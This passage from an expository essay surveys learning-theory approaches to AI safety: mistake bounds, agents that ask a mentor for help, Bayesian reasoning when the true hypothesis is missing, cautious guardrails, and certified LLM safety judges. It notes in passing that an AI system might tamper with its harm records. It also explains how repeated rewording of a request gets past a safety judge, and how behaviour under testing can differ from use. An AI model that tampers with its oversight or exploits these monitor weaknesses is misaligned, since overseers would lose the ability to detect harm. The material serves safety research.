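For infinite classes, the corresponding measure is the Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988. It is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner that doesn't randomize, while some rule in the class still fits all the answers. This can be much larger than the VC dimension. Rules of the form "yes above this threshold", for numbers between 0 and 1, have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. The adversary first asks about 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is. That leaves half of the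 range for the threshold, so the adversary asks about the middle of that half, and can repeat this forever. If the adversary can choose only a fairly spread-out distribution for each input, rather than the exact input, a finite VC dimension is enough again.

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and two co-authors developed "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner must make no mistakes, except with a small probability. It may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and each time it is then told the answer. If there are a million possible rules, the learner can answer only when all the remaining rules agree. Each "I don't know" may eliminate just one rule, so the learner could say it 999,999 times. For thresholds and intervals, there is no limit on how many times it could say it.

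Amin Sayedi and two co-authors found a trade-off between mistakes and refusals, which Goldwasser and colleagues cite. In a simple version, the learner also gives the majority's answer when fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules disagree with it. If that answer is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules are left, and the learner then answers only when they are unanimous. Until it makes a mistake, every "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,000 rules. Accepting one possible mistake therefore reduces the maximum number of refusals from 999,999 to about 2,000.

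### When the mistake comes

Jessica Taylor, in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, objects that a mistake bound limits how many errors occur but not when, so one of them may fall on a pivotal decision. Nineteen mistakes in a million decisions is an error rate of only 0.0019%, but one of the nineteen may be irreparable. The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread at random, because the learner errs when the remaining rules disagree, which tends to happen on inputs unlike any it has seen. If the decisive case is also the most unusual one, it is among the most likely to go wrong.

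Taylor considers active learning as a remedy, in which the learner looks for inputs on which the remaining rules disagree and asks a person for the answers before anything depends on them. If each question halves the remaining rules, 20 questions are enough to find the right one among a million. But sometimes no question splits them well. Suppose the class contains one base rule and 999,999 variants, each of which differs from it on a single input of its own. If the base rule is right, each question eliminates only one variant, so the learner needs 999,999 questions to be sure.

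An online learner would make at most one mistake on the same class, which has a Littlestone dimension of 1. It would follow the base rule until a mistake identified the right variant. But that mistake could be on the decisive case, and ruling it out in advance takes about a million questions. Taylor suggests that a preference for rules with short descriptions might help, since the base rule is simpler than its variants, but doesn't know whether this works. This preference would certainly give the wrong answer if a variant were true.

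### Asking a mentor

It may be possible to limit the harm from any one mistake even if nobody can control when it happens. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In situation $x$, action $a$ avoids catastrophe with probability $\mu(x,a)$, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor, whose policy is $\pi$, does when asked.

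Some assumption is necessary, because an untried action could turn out to be wonderful or disastrous. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be almost as good for a 3.1 mm spot.

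Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the right action in one section is unrelated to the right action in any other. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and guesses in the rest. With $L = 1$, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But the agent will take about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000, whereas a mentor who knows the right actions is certain to avoid it.

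The agent can do much better if it knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are spread out. At each step, an ordinary online learner proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent follows the proposal. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The online learner limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the extra risk from each mistake to $L$ times the allowed distance.

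The agent uses a stricter distance for longer runs, so that the total extra risk shrinks toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives rates for a version of this method. If a single number describes each situation and the agent takes a million steps, it makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each mistake adds about 0.1% to the risk, for a total of about 3%.

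They also prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even when actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the environment. They say this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment where errors may be irreparable. Earlier results assumed that there were finitely many situations, or that the agent could recover from any error.

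But the learner becomes "self-sufficient" only in a very distant limit. If $m$ numbers describe each situation, the number of questions in $T$ steps grows in proportion to $T^{(2m+1)/(2m+2)}$. The table omits constant factors.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
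| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

The bound on the reward lost per step, compared with the mentor, shrinks at about the same rate. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and suggest that training data collected beforehand could considerably reduce the number of questions.

They also acknowledge that the agent must measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. This requirement matters more than the number of questions, because if the agent's description of a situation omits whatever makes it dangerous, the situation will look familiar and the agent won't ask. The theorem therefore answers Taylor's objection only if danger changes gradually in the features that the agent can compare. A class with isolated exceptions, like Taylor's, would violate this assumption if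 the exceptions were catastrophic. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will be careless too.

### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. At each step the agent can do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow a policy it learned earlier. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the agent learns that reward only by following the policy. One reference situation is known to be safe, and rewards change gradually with distance from it.

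An agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations can't learn safely, so it can't come close to the best possible performance. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a certain distance of the reference situation and stops acting where the evidence shows that acting does harm. Its average loss per step, compared with the best choice, shrinks to zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This result brings back the i.i.d. assumption for situations met in use, but not for the data behind the original policy. As with the mentor, the experience needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

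Experiments on asking for help have had mixed results. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests with CoinRun, a video game where the player must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert. Several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking for help at random. The best methods were to ask when the agent's confidence was low, or to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Asking with a fixed probability works because an agent that has gone to the wrong place keeps playing until it happens to ask. Plaut notes that this requires the wrong goal to be harmless.

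Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks that involved using software tools. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information raised their average safety score by 0.40 and lowered their average helpfulness score by 0.03, on scales from 0 to 3. The experiment didn't test whether a general instruction to be careful would have worked as well.

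## Can a learner reason about possibilities outside its own model?

Most guarantees for learners that decline to answer or ask for help assume realizability, meaning that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner considers. A Bayesian learner gives each of these hypotheses a probability and updates it as data arrive. Any other hypothesis has probability zero, and no amount of data can raise that probability.

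### Confidence in the wrong hypothesis

Let $P(\tau)$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $\tau$, and let $P_\tau(D)$ be the probability of the data $D$ if $\tau$ is true. Bayes' rule gives the updated probability, called the posterior:

$$P(\tau\mid D) = \frac{P(\tau)\,P_\tau(D)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(D)}.$$

Bayes' rule normalizes over the listed hypotheses, so their posterior probabilities always add up to 1. If they all predict the data badly, the least bad one still ends up with nearly all the probability.

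Suppose the biologists consider two hypotheses about a stream and start by giving them equal probability. If the stream is healthy, 80% of its insects belong to groups that can't tolerate pollution. If it is polluted, 30% do. In fact the stream is mildly polluted, which they haven't considered, and the share is 60%. They catch 100 insects, of which 60 are sensitive to pollution. Each sensitive insect multiplies the odds of "healthy" by 0.8/0.3, and each of the others multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, so the odds become

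$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40} \approx 6{,}200 \text{ to } 1.$$

The biologists are now 99.98% sure that the stream is healthy. If they catch 1,000 insects in the same proportions, the odds rise to about $10^{38}$ to 1.

They could notice the problem with a check separate from the updating. A healthy stream should yield about 80 sensitive insects in 100, give or take 4, so a count of 60 is five standard deviations too low. They would then know that the list is wrong, but not what is missing from it.

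According to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the posterior in such cases settles on the listed hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, if observations are independent. In the example, the divergence is 0.10 for "healthy" and 0.19 for "polluted", so the posterior would settle on "healthy".

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence can still be badly wrong about a rare danger. Suppose half of a water company's samples contain sand and one in 10,000 contains a poison. Model A has the correct rate for sand but a poison rate of one in a billion. Model B has the correct rate for poison but a sand rate of 55%. After 10,000 samples, the odds are typically about $10^{17}$ to 1 in favor of A, even if one of them contained the poison.

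Realizability is hard to defend for a system that acts in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the world is computationally far more complex than the learner, so a hypothesis class containing the exact laws of physics would be too large for any learner to work with. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) add in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the world contains the learner itself, along with other systems at least as complex as it is.

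### Learning in the limit

Learners with unlimited time also depend on a list of possibilities. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner can identify a language from examples. The learner sees an endless sequence of the language's sentences and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right language.

If every possible language is finite, the learner can succeed by always guessing that the language consists of the sentences seen so far. Adding one more possibility, an infinite language that contains all the sentences, removes this guarantee, and no learner can then succeed on every language. An adversary can repeat one sentence until the learner guesses the language containing only that sentence, then add another and repeat both until the learner guesses the language containing those two, and so on. The adversary eventually lists the whole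 infinite language, but the learner never settles on a guess.

Hilary Putnam found a similar limit for prediction in 1963. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. A predictor is given a sequence of zeros and ones and assigns a probability to each possible next digit. No computable predictor can converge on the right digits for every computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its probabilities at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives 50% or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on the right digits.

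If a Bayesian learner has a countable list of hypotheses and one of them is true, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The philosopher Kevin Kelly built a general theory around this kind of conditional success, in which a method is reliable relative to a set of background assumptions if it finds the truth in every world that fits them. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, this reliability guarantees nothing in worlds that don't fit the assumptions.

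### Reserving probability for "something else"

The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Updating that probability requires knowing how likely the data would be if the catch-all were true, and nobody can state this. The 5% reserved for "something else" in the leaf example has the same problem.

Suppose the biologists had given the catch-all a prior probability of 5% and split the rest equally between "healthy" and "polluted". If they take the catch-all to mean that the share of sensitive insects could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely, its posterior probability after the 100 insects is 99.8%. If they take it to mean some unfamiliar and severe kind of pollution, with a share below 30%, its posterior probability is below 0.002%. The same 5% prior can therefore lead to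 opposite conclusions, depending on how the biologists interpret the catch-all.

The broad interpretation gives a good answer because it turns the catch-all into an ordinary hypothesis about shares of insects. It still leaves out any possibility that can't be described in those terms, such as a net full of leaves.

Another approach is to add new hypotheses as people think of them. This requires a rule against hindsight, because after observing any 100 insects, someone can propose that exactly this sequence was bound to occur. That hypothesis fits the data perfectly, whereas "healthy" gives the sequence a probability of about $2\times10^{-34}$. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed Shimony's and Putnam's ideas into a formal "open-minded" Bayesianism that accepts new hypotheses. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2022) shows that their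 version loses the guarantee of convergence to the truth, and offers a "forward-looking" version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

Economists and philosophers call the discovery of new possibilities awareness growth. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed reverse Bayesianism, a rule under which a person who discovers a new possibility keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. If the biologists give "healthy" 60% and "polluted" 40%, then discover a third possibility and give it 20%, the first two fall to 48% and 32%.

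Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can also be evidence about the old possibilities. Suppose the biologists first learn of a third possibility, contamination from a mine, by finding an abandoned mine upstream. The mine might also have caused the ordinary pollution they had already listed, so "polluted" should become more probable relative to "healthy". Whichever side is right, a rule for revising probabilities after a discovery doesn't determine how much probability the biologists should reserve for unlisted possibilities before it, or which actions they should avoid until then.

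### Listing every computable hypothesis

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list so long that it would leave out nothing a computer could represent. The data are a string of bits, and the hypotheses are all the programs that could produce such strings. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the prior weight of a string $b$ as

$$\lambda_U(b) = \sum_{\rho} 2^{-\ell(\rho)},$$

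where the sum covers every minimal program $\rho$ that makes a universal computer $U$ print a string beginning with $b$, and $\ell(\rho)$ is the program's length in bits. Roughly, this is the chance of producing $b$ by feeding coin tosses to the computer. Strings with short programs get more weight.

Part of the appeal is a guarantee that holds for any weighted mixture of predictors. Suppose predictor $\nu_i$ has weight $w_i$, and let $\xi = \sum_i w_i\nu_i$ be the mixture. Measure loss by $L(\nu,x) = \log_2(1/\nu(x))$, so that giving the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 costs one unit and giving it 1/4 costs two. Since $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$ for every string $x$,

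$$L(\xi,x) - L(\nu_i,x) \le \log_2(1/w_i).$$

The left-hand side is the mixture's regret, which is its extra loss compared with $\nu_i$. If a predictor takes 100 bits to describe and therefore has weight $2^{-100}$, the mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits higher than that predictor's, however long the string.

This holds for every string, even one that no computer could generate, so the truth doesn't have to be on the list. But if it isn't, the mixture is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best predictor on the list. In the stream example, a mixture of the two hypotheses loses at most one bit more than "healthy". Over 1,000 insects, "healthy" loses about 151 bits more than a predictor that uses the true share.

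A realistic predictor might take billions of bits to describe, which would make the bound useless. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the universal computer access all the information the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point, $q$. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but with internet access a short command can fetch it. A program that uses such commands can be short even if it relies on huge amounts of existing code and data.

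Let $M^q(x)$ be the probability that a random program with access to $q$ prints a string beginning with $x$, and let $M^{p,q}(x)$ be the same probability with access to a rival predictor's code $p$ as well. Their theorem limits the regret against that rival, $\mu_p$:

$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \le \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c.$$

The constant $c$ depends only on the choice of computer. The logarithm measures how much information about the data the rival's code contains beyond what is already in $q$. A rival that stores 10,000 bits of the answers in advance may win by 10,000 bits, but storing random bits unrelated to the data gains it nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create this extra information about the data, so they conclude that no realistic predictor can do much better.

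The main objection to Solomonoff's predictor is that nobody can run it. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. A computer can calculate a series of approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, but it can never determine how close the current one is. Sterkenburg points out that every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. Any computable method also counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

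Neth combines this problem with another, which is that the prior depends on the choice of computer. On some universal computers, "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "all zeros", so after ten zeros, expecting a one can be simpler than expecting another zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that the choice matters only for short strings, and that putting existing knowledge at the start of the string makes it long. Neth answers that priors based on different computers converge as data accumulate, but computable approximations to them don't always. Defenders therefore can't use convergence to answer the objection about the choice of computer while using approximations to answer the other objection.

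Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the predictor is an ideal, but they take evidence that neural networks favor simple functions as a sign that modern AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg thinks such findings may be significant, but only as evidence of one particular inductive bias, which suits only some data. Sterkenburg has the stronger case here, because the regret theorem applies to the ideal predictor and not to a network that merely resembles it.

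Even the ideal predictor could fail badly on a single decisive event, because the theorem limits only total loss. With a regret of 100 bits, the mixture could assign one event $2^{-100}$ times the probability that the better predictor assigns it. Taylor's objection to mistake bounds, that the error may come at the worst moment, applies here too.

### Sets of probabilities

Instead of lengthening the list, the learner can make each hypothesis less specific. The philosopher Isaac Levi represented a belief by a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions, and Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the usual decision rule, maximizing expected utility in the worst case, follows from natural axioms about preferences. For a set $\Psi$ and a reward $f$, the worst-case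 expectation is

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

The biologists could redefine "healthy" to mean that the share of sensitive insects is between 50% and 90% and may change from day to day in any pattern. The true share of 60% then fits the hypothesis, although the biologists never listed it separately.

Appel and Kosoy turn this idea into a theory of learning. A model assigns each action a set of probability distributions over outcomes. In every round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and which one can depend on what the learner did before. A household robot might use ordinary probabilities for how objects move and sets of probabilities for how people behave. Several models can be true at once, since each is only a constraint that the world may satisfy.

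They measure regret against the best reward that a true model guarantees in its worst case. The best action in hindsight would be too demanding a benchmark, because regret against it grows exponentially with the length of each episode in some of these problems. They prove that in two important special cases, total regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average regret per round. However, their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

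This work is part of infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, presented as a solution to the problem of an unlisted truth. (Diffractor is Appel's pseudonym, and Vanessa is Kosoy.) Infra-Bayesian agents use a modified form of updating. Each element of their belief is a probability distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a reward $f$ at

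$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

When an observation rules out some possible futures, ordinary updating discards them, while the infra-Bayesian rule adds their expected reward to $b$. Without this step, an agent that plans for the worst case might abandon its plan halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. If every set contains a single distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

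Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, for simple problems with a finite number of outcomes. It had lower worst-case regret than standard agents in an environment where part of the uncertainty had no known probabilities. It also chose the higher-paying option in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor has already filled a box according to what it expects the agent to do. These results show that the mathematics can be implemented for toy problems, but not that it would work for a robot in a house.

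Using sets of distributions weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, and choosing their size involves the same trade-off as distributionally robust optimization. If the share of sensitive insects falls to 45%, the biologists' constraint of 50% to 90% is false and the guarantee based on it no longer applies. A model that allows every distribution is true in every world but gives no reason to choose one action over another. Appel and Kosoy also assume that the set of possible observations and the reward for each are known. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harms that don't affect the reward, however broad the sets are.

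### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case reasoning to a Bayesian agent. The agent has a countable class of world-models, each of which gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for any course of action. It ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy

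$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, an average of future rewards that gives more weight to earlier ones.

Suppose a learner has three models, A, B and C, with posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A familiar act is worth 0.6 in all of them. A novel act is worth 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B and 0 in C.

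| Level $\beta$ | Models considered | Worst value of the novel act | Worst value of the familiar act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A | 0.9 | 0.6 | Novel |
| 0.95 | A, B | 0.1 | 0.6 | Familiar |
| 0.99 | A, B, C | 0 | 0.6 | Familiar |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over the models, get 0.818 for the novel act and choose it.

A very pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can choose an action on the agent's behalf. The agent also learns a model of the mentor. At each step it samples a world-model and a mentor-model from their posteriors and computes how much reward the mentor would get in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action when this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when that worst-case value is zero.

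In the example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.95 and the agent is sure the mentor would choose the novel act. The agent draws model A, where the mentor's advantage is 0.3, with probability 0.90. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it is below 0.3 with probability 0.15, so the agent asks the mentor 13.5% of the time.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The results don't establish how long any of this takes.

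Their main safety result is about unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened and that a program can recognize within the computing limits that define the class of models. Let $\mu$ be the true world, and let $\mu_E$ be its twin, which is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the twin's prior probability is $w(\mu_E)$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent's own action ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

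The proof relies on the twin $\mu_E$, which makes the same predictions as the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens. No data before then can therefore change the ratio of their posteriors. The true world's posterior is also unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the twin probably stays in the set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ if $\beta$ is close enough to 1. While it does, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor.

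The designers never have to define $E$ or even think of it. But $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. If the twin has a prior of $2^{-100}$, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta$ to be within about $8\times10^{-33}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability for the true world. This helps only up to a point, because the ratio of the twin's probability to the true world's stays the same. If that ratio is $2^{-50}$, $\beta$ must still be within about $9\times10^{-18}$ of 1. The theorem also applies to every unprecedented event in the class, including welcome ones.

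Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the true world is in the agent's class. It therefore covers harms that the designers can't specify only if the agent can represent the worlds in which they occur. Even if an event $E$ is an unknown unknown for the designers, it is a known unknown for the agent, because one of the agent's models already treats it as a disaster. But if the familiar act is actually worth 0 for a reason that appears in none of models A, B and C, the agent still takes it at both $\beta = 0.95$ and $\beta = 0.99$.

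Cohen and Hutter can make the assumption that the true world is in the agent's class almost harmless by using a class similar to Solomonoff's, which contains every world that a computer could simulate step by step. But then nobody can run the agent. With a smaller class, the true world must be simple enough to fit in it, which Appel and Kosoy consider unrealistic. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have a practical algorithm, but they hope that approximations to the agent will keep its caution.

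### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use similar caution to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior probability and an estimate of the probability that the action causes harm. To bound the risk, it uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product of these two probabilities.

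| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 50% | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 100% | 0.020 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 6.9% risk, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action. The cautious rule picks theory B, estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that with independent observations, the cautious estimate is eventually at least as high as the true probability of harm, but they don't show how many observations this takes.

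For observations that aren't independent, they use the highest estimate from a set of plausible theories. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the set contains A and B, and the bound is 50%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it also contains C, and the bound is 100%. The bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

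$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1% and the designers want 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005.

They tested these rules on a simulated machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. With values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging. The simulation drew the true theory from the 1,024 on the guardrail's list, so it didn't test what happens when the true theory isn't on the list.

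For example, after 10,000 of the water company's samples, model A has nearly all the posterior probability, and even the cautious rule picks it. The guardrail's estimate of the risk of poison is then one in a billion, when the true risk is one in 10,000. Any later method whose proof requires a positive prior on the truth has the same limitation.

Sometimes a learner considers the right theory, but the data can't distinguish it from a wrong one. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. Bengio and colleagues show that if $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories probably stay in the plausible set until the records first fail. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the right theory, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

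Bengio and colleagues list the need for a complete and correct theory as an open problem. They suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong without modelling the whole world. This would make that requirement easier to satisfy, as Appel and Kosoy's constraints do. But a partial theory would still have to describe the relevant danger, since a theory that covers only sand can't limit the risk of poison.

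## Can a generalization bound certify that a learned system is safe?

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose would need a theory of every relevant danger. Developers usually have only a test result and a theorem that bounds the error rate. To conclude from these that the system is safe, someone has to argue roughly as follows.

1. A generalization bound shows, with high confidence, that the system errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases from the distribution that supplied the sample.
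2. The cases in use come from that same distribution.
3. The loss counts every harm that matters.
4. The limit $\varepsilon$ is small enough for the number of times people will use the system.
5. Putting the system into use doesn't change the inputs it receives.
6. The system behaves the same way when people test it as when they rely on it.

A generalization bound provides only the first step in an argument that a learned system is safe enough to use. Each later step is a claim about the world and needs its own evidence.

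### Small error rates and many uses

Whether the limit on the error rate is low enough depends on how often the system is used and how much harm its failures do. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100,000 failures in a billion uses. That may be acceptable for a spelling checker but intolerable for a program that sets drug doses, which is why Varshney's definition of safety depends on the severity of outcomes as well as their frequency.

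The rule of three gives the number of clean tests needed for each limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Failures allowed in a billion uses, on average | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 3 billion |
| 1 in 20 billion | 0.05 | 60 billion |

Developers need about $3N/k$ tests without a failure to show that $N$ uses will produce at most $k$ failures on average. To show that the expected number of failures is at most one, they would have to run about three times as many tests as the system will ever have uses. To show a 95% chance of no failures at all, they would need about 60 times as many tests as uses. These figures are minimums because they assume that the system passes every test.

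The failures could also come all at once. Copies of one program tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so 100,000 failures could happen in one afternoon if some event gives many copies that input at the same time. The average would be the same if the failures were spread out.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death, or a stronger safety claim, would increase the number of miles required.

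| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

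The figures in the bottom row also give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The 8.8 billion miles come from the number of deaths the estimate requires, which is $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96. The safer the car, the more miles it takes to reach that number. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show the cars are safe through test driving alone before selling them, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and adopting regulations that change as evidence comes in.

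The safety benchmark set by human drivers also changes. Their death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen well below that by 2013, so a self-driving car that only matched the 1994 rate would by then have been much less safe than a human driver.

### A certificate for a language-model judge

Developers increasingly use one language model, called a judge, to check the output of another. The judge takes a prompt and a response and classifies the response as safe or unsafe. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives such judges a certified error rate.

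The method starts from an existing safety model, such as Llama Guard, and keeps its parameters fixed. Training adds a very small update, which the researchers then round and compress. Only the update counts as learned from the sample, so the complexity term in the bound depends on the update's length in bits, not on the model's billions of parameters. For one safety model with 8 billion parameters, most of the smallest update was rounding information stored separately for each layer. Storing it once for all layers cut the update from 576 bits to 80, about as much as ten letters of plain text. Because the bound covers every possible update at once, the same labelled examples can be used for both training and certification.

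Lamb and colleagues tested five judges on four collections of labelled prompts and responses. On the largest, BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the certified error ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%, with 95% confidence. For LoRA, a standard method with much longer updates, the certified error was 100%, which is uninformative. With this much data, most of the certified error comes from the judges' mistakes on the sample, so more examples would reduce it only slightly.

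These guarantees about large models are real but narrow. The certificate assumes that the monitored model's parameters, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its method of choosing words and the distribution of users' prompts all stay fixed. If any of these changes, the developer needs a new certificate, which requires a labelled sample from the new distribution. Lamb and colleagues state this limitation and place distribution shift beyond the scope of their work.

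The distribution may include attacks. The Egida collection, for example, consists entirely of attempts to get around a model's safety training. So the certificate can cover attackers, as long as they keep attacking in the same way and equally often. That is unlikely after deployment, because attackers learn which requests fail. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful responses, and an attacker tries up to 20 wordings of each request until one gets through. If the attempts are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, even though the judge is as accurate on each response as before.

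The loss is also a poor measure of harm because it counts a missed harmful response the same as a false alarm on a harmless one. If fewer than 16.9% of responses are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate below 16.9%, the lowest of the BeaverTails limits. A developer who cares mainly about missed harm needs a separate certificate for harmful responses alone, which requires enough labelled examples of them.

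### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

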